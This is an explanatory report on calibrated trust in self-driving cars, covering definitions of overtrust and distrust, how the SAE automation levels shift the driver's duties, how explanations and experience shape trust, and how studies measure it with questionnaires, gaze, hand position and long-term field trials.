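# Calibrated Trust in Self-Driving Cars: What Explaining the Car's Operating Modes and Behaviour Does

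## What is calibrated trust in a self-driving car?

Trust in a self-driving car is calibrated when it matches what the car can do in its current mode and conditions. Self-driving cars steer themselves only on certain roads and at certain speeds, and one car may have several modes that leave different amounts of work to the human. Psychologists and engineers study how people come to trust these cars, how accurate their trust is, and whether explaining the car's modes and behaviour makes that trust more accurate or merely higher.

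For about two years BMW sold a car that shows why calibrating trust is difficult. According to BMW's 2024 press release *Road to autonomous driving*, the 7 Series was the first car approved to have both the Personal Pilot L3 and the Highway Assistant. A driver moving at 50 km/h in a traffic jam on a German motorway with the Personal Pilot on may read, write messages or stream a video, but must take the wheel again within a few seconds when the car prompts for it, for example at roadworks. The Personal Pilot only works up to 60 km/h, so when the jam clears the driver changes to the Highway Assistant, which works up to 130 km/h. The car still steers and the driver's hands are still free, but the driver now has to watch the traffic all the time and be ready to steer at any moment, even without a prompt.

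In a traffic jam, the right belief for the driver is something like "the car is watching the road and will warn me in time". At 130 km/h it is closer to "the car may miss something, and I am the one who has to notice". A driver who carries the first belief into the faster mode ends up reading email while using a system designed for a driver who is watching the road. (BMW fits a camera that checks whether drivers using the Highway Assistant are attentive.) Holding the second belief in the jam is safe, but it wastes much of an option that cost €6,000. The car's visible behaviour is a poor guide to which belief is right, because the mode that drives faster and changes lanes is the one that needs supervision.

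### Trust, and what it should match

Most researchers in this field use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be another person or, as here, a car, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone watching a self-driving car on television is not vulnerable to what it does, so the question of trust does not arise.

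Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas others writing about trust between people had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being at risk. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance, meaning what the person does with the automation, is a behaviour. Lee and See separate the two because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect behaviour, so defining trust as behaviour would confuse it with these other influences. For example, a driver who trusts the Highway Assistant may leave it off because the exit is a minute away, and a tired driver may switch on a system they do not much trust.

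Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Lee and See credit the idea to a 1987 paper by Muir on trust between humans and machines, and to later work by Lee and Moray. They draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Overtrust is the area above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability, and distrust (which some authors call "undertrust") is the area below it, where trust falls short. Both terms are relative to the system's capability, so a person can think quite well of a car and still distrust it in this sense, if the car is more capable than they think. Likewise, calibrated trust in a bad system is low. The graph also requires trust and capability to share a scale, which makes calibration awkward to measure, because trust questionnaires don't measure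 trust in units of driving skill.

Lee and See add two further properties that matter for a car with several modes, because trust can be right on average but wrong for a particular mode or moment. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with low functional specificity trusts "the BMW" as a whole. If that single level of trust lies between what the two modes warrant, it is too high for the Highway Assistant and too low for the Personal Pilot, even if it is reasonable for the car overall. A driver with low temporal specificity has the right general opinion of a mode but does not revise it when conditions worsen.

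In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. Misuse can show up as a failure to monitor the system, and false alarms often cause disuse. Lee and See write that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver keeps hold of the wheel even where the automation would drive more safely and efficiently.

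The "may" in "may lead to" is needed because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Users also do not cause every bad outcome. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with the automation.

### What each mode asks of the human

SAE, an engineering society, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a trained human could drive). One car can have operating modes at different levels, as the 7 Series does, so it is better to give the level to the mode than to speak of "a Level 3 car", as people often do. Three of the levels matter most for trust.

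| Mode | Who watches the road | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The human | Supervise constantly and step in unprompted | BMW Highway Assistant |
| Level 3 | The car | Resume driving when the car requests it | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
| Level 4 | The car | Nothing; no human need be ready | Driverless taxi in a restricted area |

The human's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. According to *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper on how to define and measure trust at the different levels, the human at Level 2 is formally driving the whole time and bears full responsibility, even with both hands off the wheel. At Level 3 and above, the human is not driving while the automated mode is on.

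Each of these modes has operating limits, which are the roads, weather and speeds engineers designed it for (its "operational design domain"). The Personal Pilot's limits included motorways with separated carriageways and a top speed of 60 km/h. When a Level 3 mode is about to reach its limits, for example at a work zone or an exit, the car issues a takeover request, and the human has to resume driving within a reasonable time. The mode is then working as designed, whereas a malfunction is a failure within the limits, such as missing a stationary car on a clear day. There is less agreement about what should happen if the human does not respond. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, many argue that a Level 3 car will still need some way of bringing itself to a safe state.

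What counts as overtrust therefore depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, a driver who looks away from the road is already trusting the car too much. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away, but they overtrust the car if they fall asleep or climb into the back seat because they assume it will handle the next roadworks alone.

Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 is worth selling. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported in February that BMW would drop its Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot, with the facelift of the 7 Series that spring, and that Mercedes-Benz had paused its own. Both were turning to supervised Level 2 systems instead. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* gives BMW's reasons as limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. Other carmakers are moving the opposite way. Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous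 driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system, first for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

Level 2 systems have become good enough that some people hardly drive without them. Some Tesla owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), although it is still a Level 2 system and the driver is responsible throughout. That figure measures how much these owners rely on the car, not whether they overtrust it. Overtrust depends on whether they keep watching the road and on what they believe would happen if they stopped.

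Robotaxis are driverless taxis at Level 4. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes fleets growing on three continents and a driverless service newly open on the Las Vegas Strip. A robotaxi passenger does not have to supervise the road or answer takeover requests. *Trust in automated vehicles* concludes that overtrust is less of a worry at this level, and that the main risk is people avoiding a system that would serve them well. That seems right about misuse, since passengers have no driving duties to neglect. But their trust may still be inaccurate, because a passenger can think the car is far safer than it is without showing it in anything they do during the ride.

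Passengers also have less control than drivers. The same paper proposes that a person's trust depends partly on their sense of control over the automation, which includes the expectation that they can take the wheel back if they want to. A driver who is uneasy about a junction can act at once, while a robotaxi passenger mostly has to sit through it. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla aims to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of its robotaxi service. An owner would then have to switch from passenger to supervising driver when the car leaves a zone.

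### Three kinds of explanation

If trust should follow the mode and the moment, people in the car need to know which mode and which moment they are in. This is where explanations come in, and the word covers at least three different things:

- **An account of a mode and its limits, before use.** An owner's manual gives this, or a salesperson, or a training video. In the 7 Series it would include the 60 km/h limit and the duty to respond to a takeover request.
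- **Information about the current state, during the drive.** A light or a display can indicate which mode is on, what the car has detected, or how confident the system is.
- **A reason for a particular action.** The car brakes hard, and a voice or a line of text adds that a cyclist was pulling out from behind a van.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines an explanation as intelligible information that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome or event. The braking message easily fits this definition. A mode light does not quite fit, since it shows what the car is doing rather than why, and the survey lists "what" questions as non-causal. It still belongs in this report because designers use it for the same purpose, and because a driver who does not know the current mode can do little with a good explanation of all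 the modes.

The survey also separates *global* explanations, which cover the car's entire behaviour, from *local* ones, which cover only a part. Explaining the modes before someone uses the car is close to a global explanation. Omeiza and colleagues found that global explanations are rare in the autonomous driving literature. Most techniques they reviewed produce reasons for single decisions, often as text or as highlighted regions of a camera image. Those reasons may well help someone understand why the car braked, but no one can learn from them alone where a mode stops working.

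### From explanation to trust

Why expect any of this to calibrate trust? In a few sentences on trust, Omeiza and colleagues set out a chain of claims that many people in the field would probably accept:

1. Information about the car's operating modes gives users a better understanding of its behaviour.
2. That understanding helps them calibrate their trust.
3. Frequent failures without adequate explanation can break trust.
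4. Trust, once lost, is hard to regain.

The claim about understanding needs testing, even though it sounds obvious. The work cited for it is a general paper on how to measure explainable AI, and a driver who has read about a speed limit in the manual may not recall it in traffic, or may be wrong about which mode is on (mode confusion).

The most doubtful step is the one from understanding to calibration. Lee and See write that people tend to trust automation whose workings they can understand and which *seems* capable of doing the job. But a car can seem capable without being so. A fluent reason for every manoeuvre could raise trust in a good car and a bad one by the same amount, which would make trust in the bad car less calibrated. Omeiza and colleagues cite experiments with explanations in cars, but for the weaker claim that explanations can influence trust. They also worry that reports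 of accidents may harm calibrated trust. Such reports probably lower trust, but whether that harms calibration depends on how much people trusted the car before. For someone who was reading email at Level 2, lower trust might improve calibration. *Trust in automated vehicles* criticises some researchers for the same confusion of higher trust with better calibration, because they still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology can do.

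Calibrated trust also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. A driver can understand that a Level 2 mode needs supervision, trust it no more than it deserves, and still pick up the phone out of boredom. An explanation might therefore improve understanding, trust or behaviour without improving the other two, so a study that measures only one of them can't establish the effect on the others.

For the two claims about failure, Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues and a 2007 paper by Madhavan and Wiegmann. Both papers are about decision aids, systems that advise a person who then decides, rather than cars. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, had already discussed under-use of such aids and overreliance on them. Someone using a decision aid can reject its advice, but a car has usually braked or swerved before the person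 inside begins to wonder why, and that person's own safety is at stake. What counts as a failure is also less clear in a car. A driver who has never learned that the Personal Pilot hands back control at roadworks may mistake a takeover request for a breakdown and lose trust, while a driver who knows the limits sees the mode working as it should. The effect of a "failure" on trust may therefore depend on what the driver understood beforehand, which is another reason to test each step with people in cars.

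## How can researchers tell whether trust is calibrated?

A study of calibration has to measure both what the car can do and how much people trust it, because more trust can make calibration better or worse depending on how good the car is.

For their survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found over 1,000 papers and kept 96. They required each study to define or vary the system's ability and compare people's trust with it. They excluded studies that only compared people who received an explanation with people who did not, because such a comparison cannot show whether a rise in trust was appropriate.

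### An example with three road conditions

An invented example shows how Lee and See's calibration, resolution and specificity differ. A car has a 0.99 probability of driving a stretch of clear motorway without error, 0.80 for a stretch in rain, and 0.49 for a stretch of roadworks. Its user's trust is 0.76 in all three conditions, meaning she expects the car to succeed 76% of the time in each.

| Condition | Car's success rate | User's trust | Gap (trust minus success rate) |
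|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0.99 | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Roadworks | 0.49 | 0.76 | +0.27 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

The gaps cancel out, so a researcher who compared average trust with average performance would call this user perfectly calibrated. If we ignore the signs, the mean gap is (0.23 + 0.04 + 0.27) / 3 = 0.18. She distrusts the car on the clear motorway, where she may not bother to switch it on, and overtrusts it at roadworks, where it fails about half the time. Her resolution is zero because her trust stays the same while the car's capability falls by 0.50. Her specificity is also poor because she applies one opinion of the car to all conditions.

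Now suppose she hears an explanation that makes the car sound competent, and her trust goes up by 0.10 everywhere. The gap on the motorway shrinks to 0.13, but at roadworks it grows to 0.37. Suppose instead she hears only that the car struggles at roadworks, and her trust there drops to 0.49. The mean absolute gap halves, from 0.18 to 0.09, and she no longer overtrusts the car anywhere, even though her average trust falls to 0.67 and the mean signed gap moves from 0 to −0.09.

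The averages also depend on how much she drives in each condition, and the table gives the three conditions equal weight. If 90% of her driving were on clear motorway and the rest were split evenly, the car's average success rate would be about 0.96, and the same user would count as distrustful overall.

### Trust and reliability have no common unit

The example states trust as a probability, but real questionnaires yield answers like "5 out of 7". The success rate also depends on whether researchers count failures per kilometre, per trip or per hazard. Subtracting one number from the other, as in the table, is meaningless without a way to convert them to a common scale.

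The most common way around this is to check only whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students short videos of a car that handled 95%, 80% or 70% of hazards without crashing. The students' trust ratings were highest at 95% and lowest at 70%. This is evidence of resolution, meaning that trust changes with reliability, but it is weaker evidence of calibration, because people who overtrusted all three versions by the same amount would produce the same order.

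Another approach is to measure capability, reliance and trust on one scale from the start, so that researchers can calculate ratios between them. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which a player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with a robot called Otto. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round. The player decides what share of the work to hand over and, after every 20 pieces, reports how much they trust Otto. The paper describes the design but does not yet report any results.

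Even here, the best level of reliance may not match Otto's success rate. The belt runs at a speed that lets a player working alone sort about 80 of every 100 pieces. If that player gives Otto 20 pieces and Otto sorts half of them, the pair should sort about 90. Giving Otto 50 pieces, to match its 50% success rate, would lower the total to about 75.

*Trust in automated vehicles* reports that researchers on automated driving more often assess calibration than quantify it, and argues that assessment is more informative about how, when and why people use automation. For example, a driver who gets ready to steer because a takeover request seems likely shows well-calibrated trust, while one who distrusts a car that drives safely and legally does not. Most people would accept both judgements, but two researchers could easily score the cases in between differently.

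### What questionnaires capture

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 to 7. Seven statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) describes the questionnaire as the current standard for automated vehicles, and used a German translation of it with drivers trying automated cars in real traffic.

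Scores on the questionnaire do vary with how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust in the better self-driving car was about 1.6 standard deviations higher, a large difference. But these people only read about the car, and the text made the difference in performance obvious.

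Researchers disagree about whether the 12 answers belong in one score. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five negative items and average everything. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single score fitted the data poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. If they are right, a driver can score high on both, for example by being confident in the car on the open motorway and wary of it near roadworks. Averaging would give that driver the same middling score as someone with no strong feelings. *Trust in automated vehicles* reports a more mundane explanation. People answer negatively worded questions differently whatever the topic, so the apparent split between trust and distrust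 may come from the wording. The dispute isn't settled, and reporting both scores is safest.

The bigger weakness for calibration is that the questionnaire asks about the system as a whole, and researchers usually give it at the end because answering 12 questions would interrupt the drive. A single score at the end can't show that someone trusted the car too little on the motorway and too much in the rain. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* introduces a three-item version for repeated use.

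A driving-specific questionnaire, the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, is meant to catch these differences. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, tested it with videos and in a simulator, and found that trust in a situation is separable from general trust in automation. It has six items, all about the situation the person has just seen:

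- whether they trusted the automation
- whether they would have driven better themselves
- whether the car did well enough for them to do something else
- whether the situation was risky
- whether the car's judgement was safe
- whether the car reacted appropriately to its surroundings

Several of these are about how the car did rather than what the person expects it to do next. That matters for the result with the 95%, 80% and 70% cars. Ayoub and colleagues collected each rating just after the viewer had seen whether the car crashed, and ratings fell after a crash and recovered after the next success. A session with six crashes in 20 videos will therefore have a lower average than a session with one, even if the viewers learned nothing about how reliable the car was. Some of the apparent calibration comes from averaging in more of the low ratings that follow crashes.

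Researchers also ask people whether they feel able to calibrate their trust. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), viewers rated whether an explanation "let me judge when I should trust and not trust the AV" (automated vehicle). This rating measures satisfaction with the explanation, and a person can be confident about when to trust a car and still be wrong.

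### Eyes, hands and heartbeats

Researchers can record behaviour without stopping the drive. Gaze is the best-known example. Hergeth and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers who reported more trust looked up less often to check on the car while doing another task, and *Trust in automated vehicles* describes the relationship as strong. Gaze is harder to interpret in a Level 2 mode, where drivers have to watch the road however much they trust the car. A driver may also look at the road out of boredom, or look at it without taking anything in.

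Taking over from the automation may not be a sign of distrust. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) put 30 drivers on Dutch roads in a Toyota Corolla with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The drivers overruled the lane centring about three times a minute, and with the cruise control on they kept their feet on or above the pedals for two-thirds of the time. An experimenter in the back seat asked for trust ratings every 40 seconds, and these conflicts between driver and car had no effect on trust in the automation. That makes sense for this car, because its steering support cannot stay in lane without the driver's help, so correcting it is a normal part of using it.

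The wording of the spoken question also affected the ratings. When the automation was on, drivers rated their trust in the *situation* about 8 percentage points higher than their trust in the *automation*. Stapel and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' confidence in themselves. Someone can feel safe at Level 2 because they believe they will catch the car's mistakes, and researchers who asked about feeling safe would mistake that self-confidence for trust in the car.

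*Physiological signals* are hard to fake, and people don't have to remember to give them. Stapel and colleagues recorded skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it stood out from the baseline less than half the time. Heart rate and pupil size rose only when the car braked hard or its lane departure assist stepped in. A neural network trained on the signals failed to pick out individual risky events. The signals also respond to things other than fear of the car, so a racing heart on its own could reflect distrust of the automation, alarm at another driver or caffeine.

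The equipment also caused problems. Ten of the 30 drivers did not wear the eye tracker because they needed their own glasses. Drivers rated risk continuously by squeezing a small sensor on the thumb, but half sometimes forgot, half sometimes pressed late, and only eight had no difficulty.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

These instruments can give different results for the same people. In the video experiment, Ayoub and colleagues also paused each clip before the critical moment and asked whether the viewer wanted to take over. Viewers could change their answer after seeing the outcome. Each session had started with ten videos in which the car always succeeded or always crashed, to induce overtrust or distrust. Overall, the trust ratings followed the car's accuracy and showed no lasting effect of those ten videos. The takeover choices did not follow accuracy, but they did show a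 lasting effect. People who had begun with ten successes agreed more often with what the car went on to do and changed their minds less, whether it was 95% or 70% accurate. The ratings therefore suggest that people recalibrated within a few clips, but the choices suggest that their first impression still influenced them.

A simulator study at Old Dominion University in Virginia found a different split. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed video of 25 drivers randomly assigned to a Level 2 or Level 3 group. The simulated car behaved identically for both groups, and only the instructions differed. Each driver went through eight near-misses at junctions and motorway merges, in which an experimenter steered the other car live from a second simulator.

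The researchers measured trust with two questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues, which drivers filled in before and after the scenarios. They also coded the position of drivers' hands at five moments around each collision alert, from 1 (both resting off the wheel) to 5 (at least one at the top of the wheel). They took higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust, following earlier work by Yu and colleagues.

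The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 for hand position and the Level 3 group 2.45, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The groups did not differ significantly on the Jian questionnaire (3.56 and 3.70) or the other questionnaire (6.88 and 8.53). Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires do not capture.

A simpler explanation for the difference in hand position is that drivers followed instructions. The experimenters told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brakes, but gave the Level 3 group no such instruction. Drivers who do as they are told will hold their hands higher at Level 2 whatever they think of the car. Petkac and colleagues list compliance as a limitation, but they attribute it to the Level 3 group's instruction to be ready to take over on request.

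A fairer test of hand position is to compare drivers who had the same instructions. Within the Level 3 group, drivers who reported more distrust tended to have their hands lower (a correlation of −0.65), the opposite of what we would expect if lower hands meant more trust. This was the only significant result among several correlations in a small sample, so it may be chance, but it doesn't support using hand position to measure trust. The disagreement between hand position and the questionnaires may also be smaller than it seems. Ratings on both questionnaires also tended towards more trust at Level 3, and 25 drivers are too few to rule out a real difference in ratings.

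The study also can't show which group was better calibrated. The car was equally capable in both groups, so similar trust ratings might be right. The Level 2 drivers might also have been right to keep their hands on the wheel more, because they had a different job. Researchers therefore have good reason to report trust and reliance separately, and to compare trust with what the car can do and reliance with what the mode requires of the driver.

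### Studies in which nobody can get hurt

Wischnewski and colleagues found online and laboratory studies but no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed. This is a problem because people who watch a video are not vulnerable to the car, so their ratings are closer to a review of its driving than a measure of trust. Simulator participants have a steering wheel and something to do, but a crash still can't hurt them. On a test track the car and the braking are real, but participants can assume that the staff have planned the event and will keep them safe, so some of the trust they show is in the staff.

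In these settings, researchers can fix the car's reliability at 70%, so they know the capability against which to compare people's trust, and they can simulate as many crashes as they need. Comparisons between groups are the most credible results because no group faces real danger. If one group understands a mode better than another in a simulator, the same is likely to be true on the road. Absolute levels carry over much less well. For example, the share of people who look away from a simulated road is a poor predictor of how many would do so on a real one at 130 km/h.

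Studies on real roads expose drivers to real danger, but researchers lose much of their control over what happens. Stapel and colleagues could not stage failures in traffic, and they discouraged drivers from using the automation on roundabouts. This was responsible, but it meant they could learn little about overtrust in one of the places where it would matter most.

Laboratory cars also fail far too often to be realistic. Even the best car in the video experiment crashed at one hazard in 20, and no carmaker could sell a car like that. Researchers need frequent failures because they have little time with each person. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, most studies take place in simulators and last about two hours on average, whereas an owner may use the same system for years and never see it fail.

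## How does trust change with use?

Most people have an opinion of self-driving cars before they first ride in one. The model of trust formation that Kraus and colleagues published in 2019 starts from that opinion and follows it into the first drives. It combines Lee and See's account of trust with a 2015 model by Hoff and Bashir:

1. People differ in how readily they trust automation in general. This is a personality trait, and it sets a starting level for any new system.
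2. Advertising, manuals and tutorials then give a person expectations of a particular car. Kraus and colleagues call the result *initial learned trust*.
3. Once the car is driving, the person compares its behaviour, and whatever its displays show, with those expectations. Trust goes up or down accordingly, and the adjusted level is the starting point for the next comparison. This loop produces *dynamic learned trust*.

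In the model, what people see affects their trust by shaping their beliefs about the car. Someone watches the car brake, forms a view of how competent or predictable it is, and trusts it more or less as a result. Personality and existing beliefs affect how people interpret what they see, so one passenger may take a sudden stop as proof that the car spotted a hazard while another takes it as a mistake.

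Kraus and colleagues expect trust to change quickly at first, while people have little information about the car, and to become more stable later. Trust should rise as long as the car works and dip when something goes wrong, and their two simulator experiments found both patterns. But experience can only correct trust based on the performance a person notices. If someone's drives leave out the conditions in which the car does badly, their trust can settle at a level that fits those drives but doesn't match the car's overall ability.

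### The first few hours

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly trust settles. ACC is adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system that keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. Fifteen drivers who had never used it read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high value after the fifth drive, by which point they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours, and it did not decline afterwards.

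The curve followed the *power law of learning*, in which each repetition changes less than the one before. In its simplest form, the distance from the final level after drive *n* is proportional to *n*^(−c), where c sets the speed of learning. In an invented example with c = 1, a driver whose trust is 60 points short of its final level after the first drive would be 30 points short after the second, 12 after the fifth and 6 after the tenth. Trust would therefore rise by 48 points between the first and fifth drives, but by only 6 between the fifth and tenth. Such a curve never goes flat, so the point at which trust has "settled" is partly a matter of judgement.

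A stable level of trust may still be the wrong one. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, can say more about accuracy because they asked about specific situations. Their 106 participants worked for the Dutch road authority, and none had been in a Level 2 car before. They drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and tried two cars out of a set of 2016 Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos. They rated, from 1 to 5, how far they trusted the system to handle each of 12 situations without their taking over. They did this before the session, just after it and two weeks later. Half of the situations are shown here:

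| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Could the cars handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 | Yes |
| Car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 | Yes |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 | Not always; they sometimes left the lane in tight curves |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 | No |
| Deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 | No |
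| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 | Not tested |

Average trust across all 12 situations fell only slightly, from 3.29 before the session to 3.10 just after it. But the difference between trust in ordinary traffic and trust where a lane ends grew from 1.28 points to 2.39, so the resolution of the drivers' trust improved.

Walker and colleagues conclude that calibration improved in seven of the 12 situations, which seems a little generous. One of the seven is heavy rain, where the overall test for change did not meet the strict threshold they had set. Another is night driving, but nobody drove at night and the study contains no evidence that these cars did worse in the dark, so the lower rating could just be general caution.

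It is also unclear whether the drivers learned from using the car or from instruction. The session began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert in the front passenger seat explained the functions and prompted people to use them. No deer crossed the road, so the drivers may have inferred from the car's other weaknesses that it would miss one, as Walker and colleagues suggest, but the expert may have told them. The study is therefore better evidence for guided test drives than for experience alone.

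Most of the changes were still there two weeks later. Hartwich and colleagues found something similar in 2019. Trust after a simulator drive did not differ significantly from trust eight weeks later, just before a drive in a real automated car. Trust seems to stay fairly stable while people are not using the car.

### Why smooth drives teach little about failures

Suppose a car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 1,000, and its owner makes 500 trips a year. The chance that she sees no serious mistakes all year is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If the car were five times worse, making one on every 200 trips on average, the chance would still be about 8%. A year without serious mistakes is good evidence that the car doesn't fail every week, but it can't reliably distinguish a good car from one that is several times more dangerous.

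That calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random. In practice they cluster in particular conditions, which makes learning even harder. The cars in the Dutch study coped badly with roadworks where temporary yellow lines run alongside the white ones. An owner whose commute has no roadworks would have the same 500 successes whether or not her car could follow the yellow lines, but those successes may well make her feel better about the car as a whole.

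Careful supervision can also keep drivers from learning the car's limits. A Level 2 driver who brakes early because a lorry is about to cut in never finds out whether the car would have braked. A driver looking at a phone leaves the response to the car and learns that it usually handles the situation, so inattention tends to have no bad consequences.

Drivers can learn from the manual about limitations they have never encountered, but this knowledge does not last well. All 15 drivers in the adaptive cruise control study had read about the system's limitations. Beggiato and colleagues found that, over the two months, the limitations drivers did not experience tended to drop out of their mental models. They recommend periodic reminders.

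An experiment reported in Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, found the same fading by the second trial, along with reduced awareness of the driving situation. Drivers who had not been told about the limits became aware of them only when they encountered them. After one encounter, they did less of their other task in those situations on later trials.

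This seems to conflict with the ratings from the Dutch drivers, who still rated the cars poorly on deer after two weeks. But most of them had presumably gone back to their own cars. The drivers in the adaptive cruise control study kept using the system, and on each uneventful trip the manual's warning turned out not to matter. If this explains the difference, drivers forget rare limits faster when they use a system regularly than when they take a break from it. None of these studies compared the two directly.

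### Weeks of use: calibration or complacency?

Researchers use the term *complacency* for when people monitor automation less than they should because it has worked well so far. Several teams have lent people Level 2 cars for a month or more and filmed them driving. The recordings show how much drivers rely on the automation, but researchers have to infer how much they trust it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran two such trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. In one, volunteers around Boston drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead but requires hands on the wheel. IIHS announced early results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) and later corrected them after the researchers found errors in their video coding.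 In the corrected figures, ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A drove before two updates to the car's software, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that each group spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

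| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first fortnight, and more distracted with it in the second. This looks like typical complacency, but the last column is a reason for caution. Group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction in 0.6 hours of driving by ten people, so one or two drivers' habits could account for it. For group A, the confidence interval for the rise runs from slightly below no change to an elevenfold increase in the odds.

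The hands-off result varies even more between groups. Group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. Group B's drivers almost never let go, and group C's share rose from 1.5% to 2.0%. The 2024 analysis reports an odds ratio of 17.4 for group A, but this compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second fortnight. The "17 times" in the IIHS correction may therefore describe that comparison rather than a change over the month.

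Group C used Pilot Assist by far the most, and its drivers showed no clear increase in distraction with time. From the beginning, they were distracted for about a third of the time they used it, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. They had newer software than the other groups. The researchers had also recruited them for their motorway mileage and emphasised the system's benefits in their training, whereas the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could chance, with only nine drivers. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favour exposure as the explanation, suggesting that drivers who spend a lot of time on roads where the system performs well may become distracted sooner.

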